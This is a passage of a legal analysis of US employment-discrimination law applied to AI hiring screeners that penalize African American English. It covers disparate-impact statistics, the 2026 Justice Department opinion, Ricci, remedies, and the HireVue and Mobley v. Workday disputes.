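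The two kinds of test are strongest when a plaintiff runs both on the same applicants. The rewriting would raise the number of AAE writers who pass from 45 to 75. The Black pass rate would rise from 44% (220 of 500) to 50% (250 of 500), which would eliminate the racial gap. The comparison by race shows the gap, and the paired test shows that the response to dialect produces it. The plaintiff could then identify the practice as the deduction for AAE, which keeps a net 30 Black applicants and no white applicants out of the next round. This resembles the agencies' example of the arrest-record ban, where they looked at how many people in each group the ban rejected.

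The employer could object that the rewriting improved the answers, so the experts should have independent readers check that the content is the same. It could also deny that a deduction inside a model is a separate employment practice when nobody wrote it as a rule. The plaintiff could then challenge the whole process as inseparable, but she would have only the overall ratio of 0.88 and a z of 2.19 to support her claim. Neither test shows whether SAE is necessary for the job.

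With enough texts, even trivial differences will also be statistically significant in a paired test. If a tool gives SAE answers an extra 0.01 points out of 100, a large experiment can detect the difference, although it would change hardly anyone's result. A claimant should report how many decisions changed as well as the p-value.

### The withdrawal of the Uniform Guidelines

The Uniform Guidelines are losing federal support. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, that called the guidelines unlawful and unconstitutional. The Office of Personnel Management (OPM) then removed references to them from its rules on hiring by federal agencies. According to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References From Federal Hiring Regulations*, that change took effect on July 31 and left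 the EEOC's version valid for private employers.

The EEOC plans to withdraw its own version through two rules. One would rescind the guidelines and the other would end the duty to keep records of a procedure's impact, according to Seyfarth's *EEOC Identifies Broad Rulemaking Initiative Targeting Reporting Requirements* (2026). The agency's agenda projected a final rule on the guidelines in November 2026, effective in January 2027, and the National Law Review notes that the EEOC had not opened it to public comment. In October the agency sent the rescission to the White House for review, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* then described withdrawal as close. The EEOC does not appear to have published a final rule by early December, so the guidelines are probably still in force.

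In July the agency also voted to propose ending the yearly reports in which larger employers count their workers by race and sex (Paretti, Gokturk and Goldstein, 2026, *EEOC Proposes to Rescind All EEO Reporting and Recordkeeping Requirements*). Those reports cover employees, not applicants, so they could not supply selection rates. Ending the duty to record a procedure's impact would hurt plaintiffs more. Under the current guidelines, agencies may infer adverse impact when an employer has kept no figures and employs fewer members of a group than would be expected from the labor market.

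Courts could still use all of these tests after withdrawal. The two-standard-deviation test comes from Supreme Court decisions, and Fisher's test from ordinary statistics. Judges who have used the four-fifths rule as a starting point could continue to do so, because its force in private lawsuits has always depended on whether judges found it persuasive. Employers could newly argue that the rule deserves no weight because the regulators that wrote it have abandoned it. Withdrawal would not affect New York City's ratio, which rests on city law.

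In its opinion, the Justice Department criticizes the guidelines' detailed requirements for proving that a test relates to the job, but it does not discuss the four-fifths rule. It accepts that statistics can help prove intentional discrimination. The opinion does not have the force of law (Crowell & Moring, *DOJ Guidance Backs Away From Disparate Impact Liability*, 2026).

Dropping the four-fifths rule might help some plaintiffs who challenge a dialect penalty. The hypothetical employer can cite the rule in its defense because its selection-rate ratio of 0.88 is above 0.8. If a judge gave the rule no weight, only the statistically significant z-score of 2.19 would be left to consider. Applicants to small employers would gain nothing, because there would still be too few of them for a significance test.

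## The Justice Department's 2026 opinion against disparate-impact liability

Showing a significant gap between racial groups completes only the first step of a disparate-impact claim. The court then considers business necessity and less discriminatory alternatives. On June 9, 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (OLC), which advises the executive branch, issued an opinion on Title VII that would make both of these later steps much easier for employers. The opinion would also make it riskier for employers to fix a tool because of its racial effects.

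### From Executive Order 14281 to the opinion

In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which told agencies to stop using disparate-impact liability "to the maximum degree possible," to reconsider pending cases and consent decrees that relied on it, and to explore whether federal law could override state protections (Banks, Charles and colleagues, *Antidiscrimination Law in an AI-Pervaded World*, 2026). The Justice Department and the EEOC then stopped using the theory in enforcement (Bloomberg Government, *DOJ Unintentional Bias Memo Confounds Employers on Hiring Tests*, 2026).

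In its June 2026 enforcement plan, the EEOC prioritized intentional discrimination, which it called "inherently . . . more egregious." Epstein Becker Green's *The Death of Disparate Impact* notes that the agency used this reasoning and the executive order to justify ending its disparate-impact investigations. Kalpana Kotagal, the only commissioner appointed by a Democrat, objected that employers increasingly use AI tools that may be biased.

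The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, had asked OLC in February whether Title VII's disparate-impact provisions were constitutional as the agency interpreted them. OLC answered that they were not, and the Justice Department presented the opinion as carrying out the executive order. Three days later, a companion OLC opinion on lending concluded that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act creates no disparate-impact liability. Because Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, OLC could not plausibly conclude the same about that statute and narrowed the doctrine instead.

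### The constitutional argument and its three limits

The Constitution forbids the government to discriminate by race, but the Supreme Court held in *Washington v. Davis* (1976) that a neutral law does not violate this rule merely because it affects races unequally. OLC argues that disparate-impact liability pushes employers to discriminate, because an employer that fears a lawsuit over unequal results may adjust its decisions by race. In OLC's view, the government may not pressure a company into doing what the government itself may not do.

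OLC's main support is *Louisiana v. Callais*, a voting rights decision from April 2026. Congress had amended the Voting Rights Act in 1982 so that plaintiffs could win by showing discriminatory results without proving intent. In *Callais*, the Supreme Court held that the amended provision imposes liability only when the circumstances strongly suggest intentional discrimination. OLC would read Title VII similarly, so that disparate impact reaches "only those practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination." Morenoff (2026) calls this a saving construction, a reading that lets a court avoid striking the statute down.

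OLC derives three limits from this approach:

1. An employer shows business necessity if its practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose. OLC presumes that common selection tools, such as background checks, aptitude tests, SAT scores and high school graduation requirements, relate to the job.
2. The plaintiff must show that the challenged practice itself caused the disparity, and must allege facts supporting this from the start of the case. OLC does not mention the statute's exception for decision processes whose parts cannot be pulled apart.
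3. The plaintiff must prove that an alternative would serve the employer equally well, taking account of cost and other burdens. If its cost or effectiveness is reasonably debatable, the employer wins.

The Supreme Court struck down diploma and aptitude test requirements in *Griggs*. OLC replies that the company's history of segregation and the timing of its new tests created a serious risk of intentional discrimination. But the Court ruled against the company while accepting that it had no discriminatory intent, so that risk was not the basis for the decision.

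The 1991 amendments are another difficulty for OLC. Congress declared that it was codifying business necessity as the Court had explained it in *Griggs* and other decisions before *Wards Cove*. It also tied the rules on alternatives to the law as it stood on June 4, 1989, the day before the Court decided *Wards Cove*. Yet OLC cites *Wards Cove* for the requirement that an alternative be equally effective, including in cost. OLC can partly answer that the language comes from an earlier case, *Watson v. Fort Worth Bank & Trust* (1988), but only four justices joined that part of *Watson*.

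### Whom the opinion binds

OLC's opinion guides executive agencies but does not bind courts, as the National Women's Law Center notes in *The Office of Legal Counsel's Opinion on the "Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability"*. The center warns that employers who follow the opinion do so at their own risk. It cites a March 2026 decision in which a federal court in California rejected OLC's reading of a different statute, which governs funding for the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau.

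The 1991 statute, *Griggs* and state rules therefore remain law. A worker has to file a charge with the EEOC before suing under Title VII, but she can sue even if the agency refuses to pursue the charge. Title VII protects an employer that relied in good faith on the EEOC's written interpretation, but employers could use that defense for relying on OLC's views only if the EEOC formally adopted them.

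Economists and lawyers who advise employers told Bloomberg Government that companies should keep checking their selection tools for unequal effects, because private plaintiffs and states can still sue. One lawyer expected courts to hear few disputes over current practices until after Trump leaves office, when a new administration could return to the old enforcement priorities.

### Replies from critics and supporters

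The law professors Pauline Kim and Olatunde Johnson published a direct reply, and its abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Kim & Johnson on the Constitutionality of Disparate Impact* (2026). They argue that OLC misdescribes the doctrine, which does not require racially proportional results, and that OLC offers no evidence that the doctrine forces employers to discriminate. OLC's main example is *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), in which a city threw out a promotion exam for fear of a disparate-impact suit and lost because its fear was not well founded. OLC takes this as proof that the doctrine creates pressure even where no liability exists, but the case also shows that an employer is already liable under Title VII if it gives in to that pressure without good reason.

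The two sides also disagree about how far *Callais* extends. In *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, Burrows (2026) calls the case irrelevant to hiring because it concerned a voting district that a state had drawn on the basis of race. Burrows, who chaired the EEOC from 2021 to 2025, adds that Title VII lets employers keep any requirement that is truly job-related if no less discriminatory alternative exists. This is a good distinction, since an employer can remove an unjustified barrier without classifying anyone by race.

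Banks and colleagues also reject OLC's conclusion but are less confident that the Supreme Court will. In the Voting Rights Act, Congress gave perhaps its clearest instruction ever to consider racial effects, and the Court narrowed it anyway. Five weeks after *Callais*, a majority referred in an unsigned order to "our colorblind Constitution." Supporters of OLC's opinion hope that the Court will go further. A post on the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) describes the opinion as a request to "update" *Griggs* as *Callais* updated an earlier voting rights precedent.

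State attorneys general do not appear to have answered the opinion in detail, even in states that plan to keep bringing disparate-impact cases. The Supreme Court has not ruled on OLC's argument, and until it does, lower courts have to follow *Griggs*. They should therefore apply the established test to a suit filed today, but the Supreme Court could apply a stricter one if the case reached it.

### A writing job and a warehouse job

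The hypothetical screener passes 50% of answers in Standard American English (SAE) and 30% of those in African American English (AAE), which produces a statistically significant gap between Black and white applicants. Whether the employer can justify the gap depends on the job and on which reading of Title VII the court applies.

Suppose a publisher uses the tool to hire copy editors who correct manuscripts into SAE. Under the established test, the publisher has a strong case, because the job requires writing SAE and applicants know that their applications are writing samples. The weakness in its case is that the tool scores how applicants chose to write about themselves, and someone who writes "he runnin" in a personal answer may still edit manuscripts well. A plaintiff could propose a short editing exercise as an alternative. Under OLC's reading, she would also have to prove that the exercise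 costs no more than the screener, which she probably couldn't do if people have to write and grade it.

An employer hiring warehouse staff would find the same score harder to defend under the established legal test. Workers may have to read labels and safety notices in SAE, but reading SAE is a different skill from writing it. Burrows describes a similar problem in a case the EEOC resolved in 2021. A trucking company had rejected women because of a test, without evidence that the test was related to driving. Many of the women had already done the work successfully.

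The warehouse could argue that people who write carefully also work carefully. To support this, it would need to compare the scores of workers it hired with a measure such as packing errors or attendance. Supervisors' ratings would be weaker evidence because supervisors may have the same bias as the tool, and in *Albemarle* the Supreme Court criticized a study that relied on supervisors' vague rankings. Even a good correlation might not justify the deduction for AAE, because the tool could predict reliability from what applicants say about their past jobs even if the points it takes off for dialect don't help predict it.

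The result may therefore depend on how the court defines the practice. The plaintiff will describe it as a deduction for AAE and argue that the deduction has nothing to do with moving boxes, while the employer will describe it as an assessment of written answers. Even if the court accepts the employer's description and finds that the assessment as a whole predicts performance, the plaintiff can propose the same assessment without the deduction as a less discriminatory alternative.

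Under OLC's reading, the warehouse would probably win. An AI score for written answers resembles the aptitude tests that OLC presumes to be job-related, and an employer can easily claim that clear writing helps in any workplace. OLC would still allow liability for an arbitrary barrier with no plausible relation to the job, and deducting points for a missing verb in an application to pack boxes comes close to that. But OLC looks for likely intent, and an employer that does not know about the deduction probably did not intend its effect.

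Many jobs fall between these two. A company that answers customers by text chat can reasonably want a consistent house style and can train new staff to use it. But it could not defend the screener by saying that its customers dislike dealing with Black people, because OLC itself treats decisions based on customers' racial preferences as intentional discrimination.

### When a better model counts as an alternative

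Suppose a second model predicts job performance as well as the first but has no dialect gap. Under the established test, it is a less discriminatory alternative if the employer could use it and refuses to. Such models may well exist, since the two closely related Llama-based reward models in Yang's audit had opposite dialect biases. A plaintiff would still have to test candidate models on the employer's own task.

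Proving equal accuracy is harder because it requires data on how well workers performed, which employers have only for the people they hired. The choice of performance measure also matters. If managers underrate AAE speakers, a model that penalizes AAE will look more accurate than a fair model because it better predicts the managers' ratings.

Accuracy and equal results can also conflict. Banks and colleagues explain that if groups differ in the outcome a model predicts, the most accurate model will select them at different rates, so closing the gap reduces accuracy. They also cite a study of machine learning in public policy that found the loss could be negligible in practice. For the warehouse job, removing the dialect penalty probably wouldn't reduce accuracy, because the penalty adds noise to a prediction about packing. For a copy editor job, removing it may deprive the model of useful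 information.

A plaintiff should make the employer a specific offer that names the model, its price and its test results, because the statute requires the plaintiff to show that the employer refused the alternative. Such an offer would matter even under OLC's reading, because OLC accepts that refusing an equally effective alternative with no drawbacks supports a strong inference that the employer's stated reason is a pretext. If a vendor offered a warehouse the same tool at the same price but without the penalty, the warehouse could not safely rely on the opinion to turn it down. A new model that requires months of testing or a change of vendor would probably fail OLC's test because of the added cost.

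### *Ricci* and the risk of fixing a tool

An employer that discovers the penalty may want to remove it, but *Ricci* limits what an employer can do because of race. In 2003, New Haven, Connecticut, gave written and oral exams to firefighters seeking promotion. On the captain's exam, 64% of white candidates and 37.5% of Black candidates passed. No Black candidate scored high enough on either the captain's or the lieutenant's exam for immediate promotion. The city discarded the results and promoted nobody, and a group of mostly white firefighters sued.

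The Supreme Court ruled 5–4 for the firefighters. The city had thrown out the exam results because of the race of the people who did well, which was disparate treatment. An employer can justify doing so only if it has a "strong basis in evidence" that it would otherwise have lost a disparate-impact case. The impact ratio of 0.59 was well below four-fifths, but the Court said a statistical gap alone was not enough. The city also needed strong evidence, which it lacked, that the exams were not job-related or that it had refused an equally valid, less discriminatory alternative.

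OLC's opinion makes this defense harder to use. If disparate-impact liability covers only practices that suggest intentional discrimination, an employer will rarely have strong evidence that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. An employer that checked its tool, found a racial gap and acted to close it could then be liable for the fix, even though it would not have been liable for the gap.

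The same Court left more room for changes made before a test is given, writing that Title VII allows an employer to consider how to design the test so that everyone has a fair opportunity regardless of race. Banks and colleagues note that this may confine *Ricci* to cases like New Haven's, where candidates had studied for months before the city changed its mind, but warn that a court could apply *Ricci*'s reasoning to an employer that retrains a screener to narrow a racial gap. They cite Ho and Xiang, who expect courts to treat most methods of making algorithms fairer as affirmative action. Kim, whom they also cite, argues by contrast that correcting a model's bias does not classify anyone by race.

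OLC takes the stricter view that even a neutral change is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to alter the racial balance. The Supreme Court may soon address a related issue in a case from Montgomery County, Maryland. Balingit (2026), in *Supreme Court to hear case on race in middle school admissions*, reports that parents accuse the school district of designing a race-neutral admissions policy to admit fewer Asian American students. The lower courts dismissed the suit because those students' share of places still exceeded their share of applicants. The justices agreed in October to decide whether parents must show disproportionate harm to prove intentional discrimination.

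The case concerns public schools, but Law360's *Justices Poised To Scrutinize Bias Test Disfavored By Trump* suggests that it could affect employment law. If the parents win, a white applicant might more easily challenge a retrained screener, even if white applicants still passed at the same rate as everyone else. The applicant would still have to prove that the employer retrained it for a racial purpose, which under *Feeney* requires more than knowing that the change would help one group.

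### Three ways to remove the penalty

A separate provision of Title VII bars employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, using different cutoffs or otherwise altering the results because of race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Congress added it in 1991, ending a practice the federal employment service had used in the 1980s. The service ranked people who took its aptitude test only against others of their own racial group, so the same answers could earn a Black applicant a higher percentile than a white one. The ban has no exception for business necessity or for a strong basis in evidence.

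One remedy is to add dialect pairs to the training data to teach the model to score the same answer equally in AAE and SAE. This carries fairly little legal risk because the pairs describe language rather than applicants, the developer can add them before anyone applies, and the finished model uses the same procedure to score every applicant's answer. The reason for the change still matters, since correcting a model that marks down good answers is a safer purpose than increasing the number of Black hires, provided that the stated purpose is true.

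The technical case for this remedy is weaker, because counterfactual fairness finetuning had mixed results on ratings of tweets, and calibrated accommodation pairs have not been tested on grading.

An employer can also remove the penalty for everyone, for example by not scoring grammar in jobs that do not need it or by converting all answers to SAE before the model sees them. This would equally help a white Southerner whose dialect shares features with AAE. It is legally the safest of the three options and the easiest to explain, at least for the warehouse job. For the copy-editing job, it would hide a skill the employer needs to measure. Conversion software could also change an answer's meaning or make a weak one seem stronger.

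In the invented example, the original screener passed 720 of the 1,500 applicants. If the employer removes the penalty but still wants 720 people, it has to raise the cutoff, and every group then passes at 48%. AAE writers gain 27 places, while white applicants lose 20 and Black applicants who write in SAE lose seven. The losses fall on SAE writers of both races at the same rate, which would help the employer show that it was correcting a dialect error. But if the employer rescored a round after telling people they had passed, those who lost their places would have a complaint much like the New Haven firefighters'.

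The riskiest remedy is to detect AAE and raise the score of any answer that contains it. The employer could argue that it is adjusting for dialect rather than race, since white AAE writers would get the increase and Black SAE writers would not. A court might accept this argument if it regards dialect as changeable, as the Eleventh Circuit regarded hairstyles. But if the employer chose the size of the increase to equalize Black and white pass rates, the dialect label would look like a proxy for race, and the ban on score adjustment would probably apply.

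Detection errors also make the bonus unfair. Suppose software recognizes 80% of the AAE answers in the example, wrongly flags 2% of the SAE answers, and gives each flagged answer a bonus that exactly offsets the average penalty. It would miss 30 of the 150 AAE writers, whose pass rate would stay at 30%. It would also give the bonus to 27 SAE writers, who would then pass at a rate of about 70% if scores follow a bell curve. About five of them would pass only because of the error, and any rejected SAE writer with a slightly better answer could point to them in court.

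## The HireVue and Workday disputes: who answers for a biased hiring tool

An employer often buys its screening tool from a software vendor, which may have built the tool on an AI laboratory's language model. A rejected applicant has to decide which of these companies to pursue. Two disputes have tested whether a vendor can be liable along with the employer, or instead of it. In one, a Deaf employee filed charges against both her employer and HireVue, which provided the employer's video interviews. In the other, job applicants sued Workday but none of the employers that used its software.

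### D.K. and the automated interview

D.K. is a Pawnee woman who is Deaf and speaks English with a deaf accent. She worked five tax seasons for Intuit, which makes TurboTax. According to the ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025), she earned a bonus every year and helped lead a team of about 400 tax staff. In 2024 she applied for promotion to seasonal manager. Intuit sent her to an automated interview run by HireVue, which sells hiring assessments. A recorded interviewer asked her roughly a dozen questions, and she answered on video.

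D.K. had warned Intuit a year earlier that HireVue's interviews might exclude disabled applicants. Before her interview, she asked for a person to caption the questions. Intuit told her to turn on HireVue's subtitles, but she couldn't find the option and had to rely on her browser's less accurate automatic captions. After Intuit rejected her, she received feedback that she believes HireVue's software generated. It advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening."

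The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and its partners filed the complaint on March 19, 2025, with Colorado's civil rights agency and the EEOC, as HR Dive reported. They accuse HireVue and Intuit of violating the Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), Title VII and Colorado's anti-discrimination statute. The Title VII claim is that HireVue's technology has a disparate impact by race. The ACLU calls HireVue an employment agency, an agent of employers and an indirect employer, meaning a company that controls people's access to jobs elsewhere. It also accuses HireVue of aiding Intuit's violation of Colorado law.

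The complaint deals with dialect more directly than the Workday case does. The ACLU alleges that HireVue's software can transcribe an applicant's speech, interpret the text with a language model and then score it, so a transcription error affects both the interpretation and the score. The complaint cites a study in which several speech recognition systems got half the words wrong, on average, for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. It argues that such software is also likely to work worse for speakers of Indigenous dialects of English. It also cites a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues, which found that five companies' systems got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers.

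The ACLU also cites Hofmann and colleagues' dialect experiments as evidence of bias in the kind of language model that HireVue customizes. HireVue's model appears to be based on RoBERTa, a 2019 model with no preference tuning. Proving these allegations would therefore show that an automated interview can penalize a way of speaking, but not that preference tuning caused the penalty.

Both companies denied wrongdoing. Intuit told reporters that it provides reasonable accommodations to all applicants, and HireVue's chief executive said that Intuit had not used an AI-based assessment in this interview. If he is right, the race claim would have little support, because the complaint gives neither D.K.'s score nor any selection rates for Indigenous applicants. The claim about captions would survive, because it concerns how the companies ran the interview.

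The disability claim is also easier to prove than the race claim. The ADA forbids unjustified tests that tend to screen out even one person because of a disability, so D.K. does not need statistics about a group. AAE speakers cannot use this rule, because a dialect is not a disability.

Neither agency appears to have announced a decision by early December 2026. The EEOC keeps charges confidential, so the parties could have settled without public notice. The EEOC has stopped investigating disparate impact, so the race claim now has a better chance with Colorado's agency or in a private lawsuit.

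### *Mobley v. Workday* and the vendor as agent

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He graduated from Morehouse, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's software and that every employer rejected him. He once applied at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection at 1:50 a.m. Hewlett Packard also turned him down for a job with the same requirements as the contract work he was already doing there.

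Mobley sued Workday in a federal trial court in northern California in February 2023. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint, but her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024) let the main claims in his second one proceed. A judge deciding a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true, so Lin did not decide whether Workday's tools discriminate.

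Title VII defines "employer" to include "any agent" of an employer. Workday argued that this only makes employers responsible for what their agents do. Lin held that agents are also liable when an employer has handed them a traditional function such as rejecting applicants. Federal appeals courts in other regions had already reached that conclusion about human agents and benefits administrators, and she saw no reason to treat software differently.

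Workday relied on a Ninth Circuit decision that individual supervisors are not personally liable under Title VII. Lin answered that the decision protects supervisors because they have limited means and because the employer that controls them will pay anyway. Neither reason applies to a large vendor whose customers don't control how its tools work.

At the hearing, Lin asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject every graduate of a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer agreed that employers unaware of the design could not be liable for intentional discrimination. She concluded that nobody would be liable unless the law covered the vendor.

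She also limited the rule. If an employer sorts applicants by age in a spreadsheet and rejects the older ones, the company that makes the spreadsheet software is not an agent, because the software takes no part in deciding whom to hire. An email provider that delivers rejections is not an agent either. Workday's tools, by contrast, allegedly recommend some applicants and reject others.

Mobley's other theories failed or remained undecided:

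- Lin dismissed for good the claim that Workday is an employment agency. An agency finds workers for employers, and Mobley had found the jobs himself.
- She dismissed the claim that Workday had aided discrimination under California law, because he had not named an employer that discriminated or alleged that Workday knew of it.
- She dismissed the claims of intentional discrimination, since knowing that a tool has unequal effects is not the same as intending them.
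- She did not decide whether Workday is an indirect employer.

The disparate-impact claims went ahead. Workday argued that its tools vary from customer to customer, so Mobley had not identified a single practice. Lin thought that more than 100 rejections across many industries, some sent in the middle of the night, made a common cause plausible. That was enough for Mobley to start collecting evidence, but to win he will need data on how other applicants fared.

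### The age collective and the rulings of 2026

In May 2025, Lin allowed the age discrimination claim to proceed as a nationwide collective action, which people join by opting in. Holland & Knight (2025) describe the group as applicants aged 40 and over who did not receive employment recommendations through Workday's platform. Workday again objected that its tools work differently for different customers. According to the law firm Proskauer, Lin found that this did not matter at that stage because the members shared the same injury: they were "denied the right to compete on equal footing with other candidates."

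In July 2025 the judge added applicants screened by HiredScore, a product Workday had acquired, to the lawsuit, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. Applicants had until March 7, 2026, to join, according to *Federal Court Authorizes Notice in Lawsuit Challenging AI Hiring Software* (2026), a press release from the plaintiffs' lawyers, Wiggins Childs Pantazis Fisher & Goldfarb.

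The collective action does not cover race claims. Congress gave age claims this opt-in procedure, but a group claim under Title VII has to meet the stricter rules for class actions. In June 2026, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* still described the suit as a proposed class action. An AAE speaker who brought a group claim against a vendor would have to meet the same rules and show that one feature of the tool affected the whole class.

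In November 2025, Mobley asked to add three plaintiffs and several claims, which alleged sex discrimination under Title VII and sex, race and age discrimination under California's Fair Employment and Housing Act (FEHA). Lin allowed the additions, although in January 2026 she said that evidence indicated the plaintiffs' lawyers had been "asleep at the wheel."

On March 6 she held that job applicants, not only employees, can bring disparate-impact claims for age discrimination. HR Dive reports that she also dismissed some of the California claims and one plaintiff's disability claim but gave the plaintiffs until March 27 to try again. In *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday*, the employment lawyer Bussing summed up the order as "not much, carry on" and thought other commentators had made too much of it.

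A May ruling on evidence could matter more to future plaintiffs. The plaintiffs had asked for the results of Workday's own bias tests, and a magistrate judge refused. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, explains that attorney-client privilege covered the tests because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and used the results. Privilege does not normally cover the underlying facts, such as who applied and whom the tool rejected. Plaintiffs may therefore have to obtain those records and pay for their own tests.

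On June 22, Lin let the revised California claims proceed. The plaintiffs tied the claims to California by alleging that Workday designs and runs its tools from its headquarters there, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion*. HR Dive reports that Workday did not dispute this. Lin therefore held that people who live and apply for jobs in other states can use California law against conduct that took place in California.

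She also rejected Workday's argument that it could be liable under FEHA only if its customers were. In *Raines v. U.S. Healthworks Medical Group* (2023), the California Supreme Court had held that a business acting as an employer's agent is directly liable for its own part in activities that FEHA regulates. The plaintiffs can therefore sue Workday without first proving that any employer broke the law.

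The same order let a plaintiff with asthma and a history of cancer continue her disability claim. She alleges that hiring algorithms treat medical leave, or a work history that suggests treatment and recovery, as a sign of poor health. An AAE speaker could similarly argue that a model treats dialect as a sign of race. But Maatman and colleagues describe the dispute as being over whether the plaintiff had permission to add these allegations, so the order only weakly supports the theory itself. Lin threw out two other additions because the plaintiffs lacked permission: a race claim on behalf of Asian American applicants, and a theory that Workday is liable as an employer because it uses the same procedures to hire its own staff.

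In July the judge refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling immediately. Workday denies the allegations, and the case still appears to be pending. No court has decided whether its tools discriminate.

In *Harper v. Sirius XM*, filed in Michigan in 2025, a Black applicant sued the employer instead of the vendor, alleging that its AI screening software rejected him because of his race. In *Kistler v. Eightfold*, filed in California in 2026, applicants argue that the vendor's reports on them are consumer reports, which they have a right to see and correct. This claim doesn't require them to prove discrimination.

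### A vendor's decisions at 156 employers

Mobley's case depends partly on the idea that one vendor's software can shut the same people out of many jobs. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) tested that idea in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, using real decisions by the vendor pymetrics. Mobley's complaint alleges that Workday's tools incorporate pymetrics. The data covered 4,197,168 applications by 3,372,132 people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022.

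Applicants to these jobs play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 of the client's current employees from those of random people in the pymetrics database. The models recommended 58.2% of applicants on average, and employers typically rejected the rest without human review.

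About 40% of applicants reported their race. Across all jobs, the models recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.90, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. But when the researchers looked at each position separately, 10.6% of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants had an impact ratio below 0.8 and a gap that was statistically significant after correcting for the number of tests.

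Those positions received 39,986 applications from Black applicants, or 25.87% of all their applications. If the models had recommended Black applicants at the same rate as the most successful group, another 11,513 of these applications would have passed. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions showed adverse impact, and those positions received 14.74% of all applications from Asian applicants.

A vendor's overall figures can therefore hide large gaps at particular employers. Tests during development can also miss these gaps, which appeared even though pymetrics tried to remove adverse impact from each model before clients used it. A claimant should ask for the tool's results for the job she applied for.

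The study gives mixed support to Mobley's argument from repeated rejection. Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% failed all ten screens, significantly more than expected if the decisions were independent. In an earlier experiment, other researchers sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large companies, and repeated rejections were about as common as expected by chance. One reason for the difference may be that pymetrics reuses an applicant's game results for up to 330 days.

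But when the researchers ran 939 randomly chosen applicants through 495 of the models, even the least successful passed 52 of them. In a more realistic simulation, an applicant needed 25 applications to be 99.9% sure of passing at least one screen, compared with ten if the decisions were independent. If Workday's tools behaved like those of pymetrics, failing more than 100 screens would be very unlikely, even if one vendor supplied them all. Some of Mobley's rejections may have come from recruiters after he had passed a screen, or Workday's tools may have given him more consistent results than the games gave their applicants.

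Bommasani and colleagues could not measure a dialect penalty because the games contain no speech or writing. But a penalty on AAE in a widely used language model could spread in a similar way, because an applicant who writes in the same dialect each time would face it at every employer whose screening tool had the same fault.

### From the laboratory to the employer

Suppose a laboratory trains a reward model that favors SAE and tunes a language model with it. A vendor builds a screener on the tuned model, and an employer uses the screener to reject a woman who writes in AAE. The legal roles that each company might fill are these:

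| Possible role | Employer | Vendor | Laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Yes, if it has at least 15 employees | Perhaps, as an indirect employer | Only for its own staff |
| Employment agency | No | Only if it finds candidates for employers | Only if it runs a recruiting service |
| Employer's agent | No | Yes, if the employer lets the tool reject or recommend applicants | Unlikely if it only supplies a general model |
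| Aider, under some state laws | No, because its own violation is the one others aid | Only if it knew of the employer's violation | Only if it knew of the employer's violation |

The employer is the easiest party to hold liable because it chose the screener and acted on the result. It cannot avoid Title VII by outsourcing its hiring decisions. The claimant has to win the usual disparate-impact argument, but she does not need to show that the employer understood the model or knew it penalized her language variety. FEHA covers smaller companies than Title VII does, since it applies to employers with five or more employees.

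To sue the vendor as the employer's agent, an applicant also has to show that the employer gave the vendor part of the hiring decision. Automatic rejections are the best evidence of this. If the tool only displays a score and recruiters read every application, the vendor can argue that it only supplied information and the employer made the decision. How recruiters behave should matter more than what the contract calls the score, because a recruiter who never opens low-scoring applications has in effect let the software decide. Judge Lin's rulings do not bind other judges, and Workday can still appeal after a final judgment.

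A vendor counts as an employment agency only if it brings employers and workers together, for example by searching for candidates and inviting them to apply. To be an indirect employer, it must have unusual control over a person's access to jobs at another company. A vendor whose software serves most employers in an industry would be more likely to have that control than one with a few clients.

Title VII does not prohibit aiding another company's discrimination, but several states do, including California and Colorado. In California, the claimant must prove that the employer discriminated, that the vendor knew the employer's conduct was unlawful, and that the vendor gave substantial help. A vendor that had never tested its tool for dialect bias would probably lack that knowledge. Since *Raines*, a California claimant is better off suing the vendor as the employer's agent, because she then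 doesn't have to prove that the vendor knew the conduct was unlawful.

No court appears to have held a laboratory liable for discrimination by a hiring tool built on its model. A claimant's most likely theory is again agency, and Lin's examples both help and hurt it. A language model that judges an applicant's answer contributes much more to the decision than a spreadsheet does. But the employer delegated the screening to the vendor, and a laboratory that sells general access to its model may not know that anyone uses it for hiring. The claimant would have to show that the laboratory had agreed to do some of the screening on employers' behalf. That might be possible if the laboratory had tuned a model to a vendor's hiring criteria or sold its reward model for scoring applicants.

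A laboratory could also enter the hiring business itself. In September 2025, OpenAI announced plans for a platform to match workers with employers. A company that runs such a service looks much more like an employment agency than Workday did in Mobley's complaint.

Aiding would be harder to prove against a laboratory than against a vendor. A laboratory may learn from published audits that models like its own can penalize AAE, but that doesn't mean it knows a particular employer is breaking the law. An applicant could strengthen her case by sending the laboratory evidence about that employer's tool. If the laboratory then kept supplying the model without investigating, she could argue that it knew. Ordinary sales to a vendor might still not count as substantial help to the employer.

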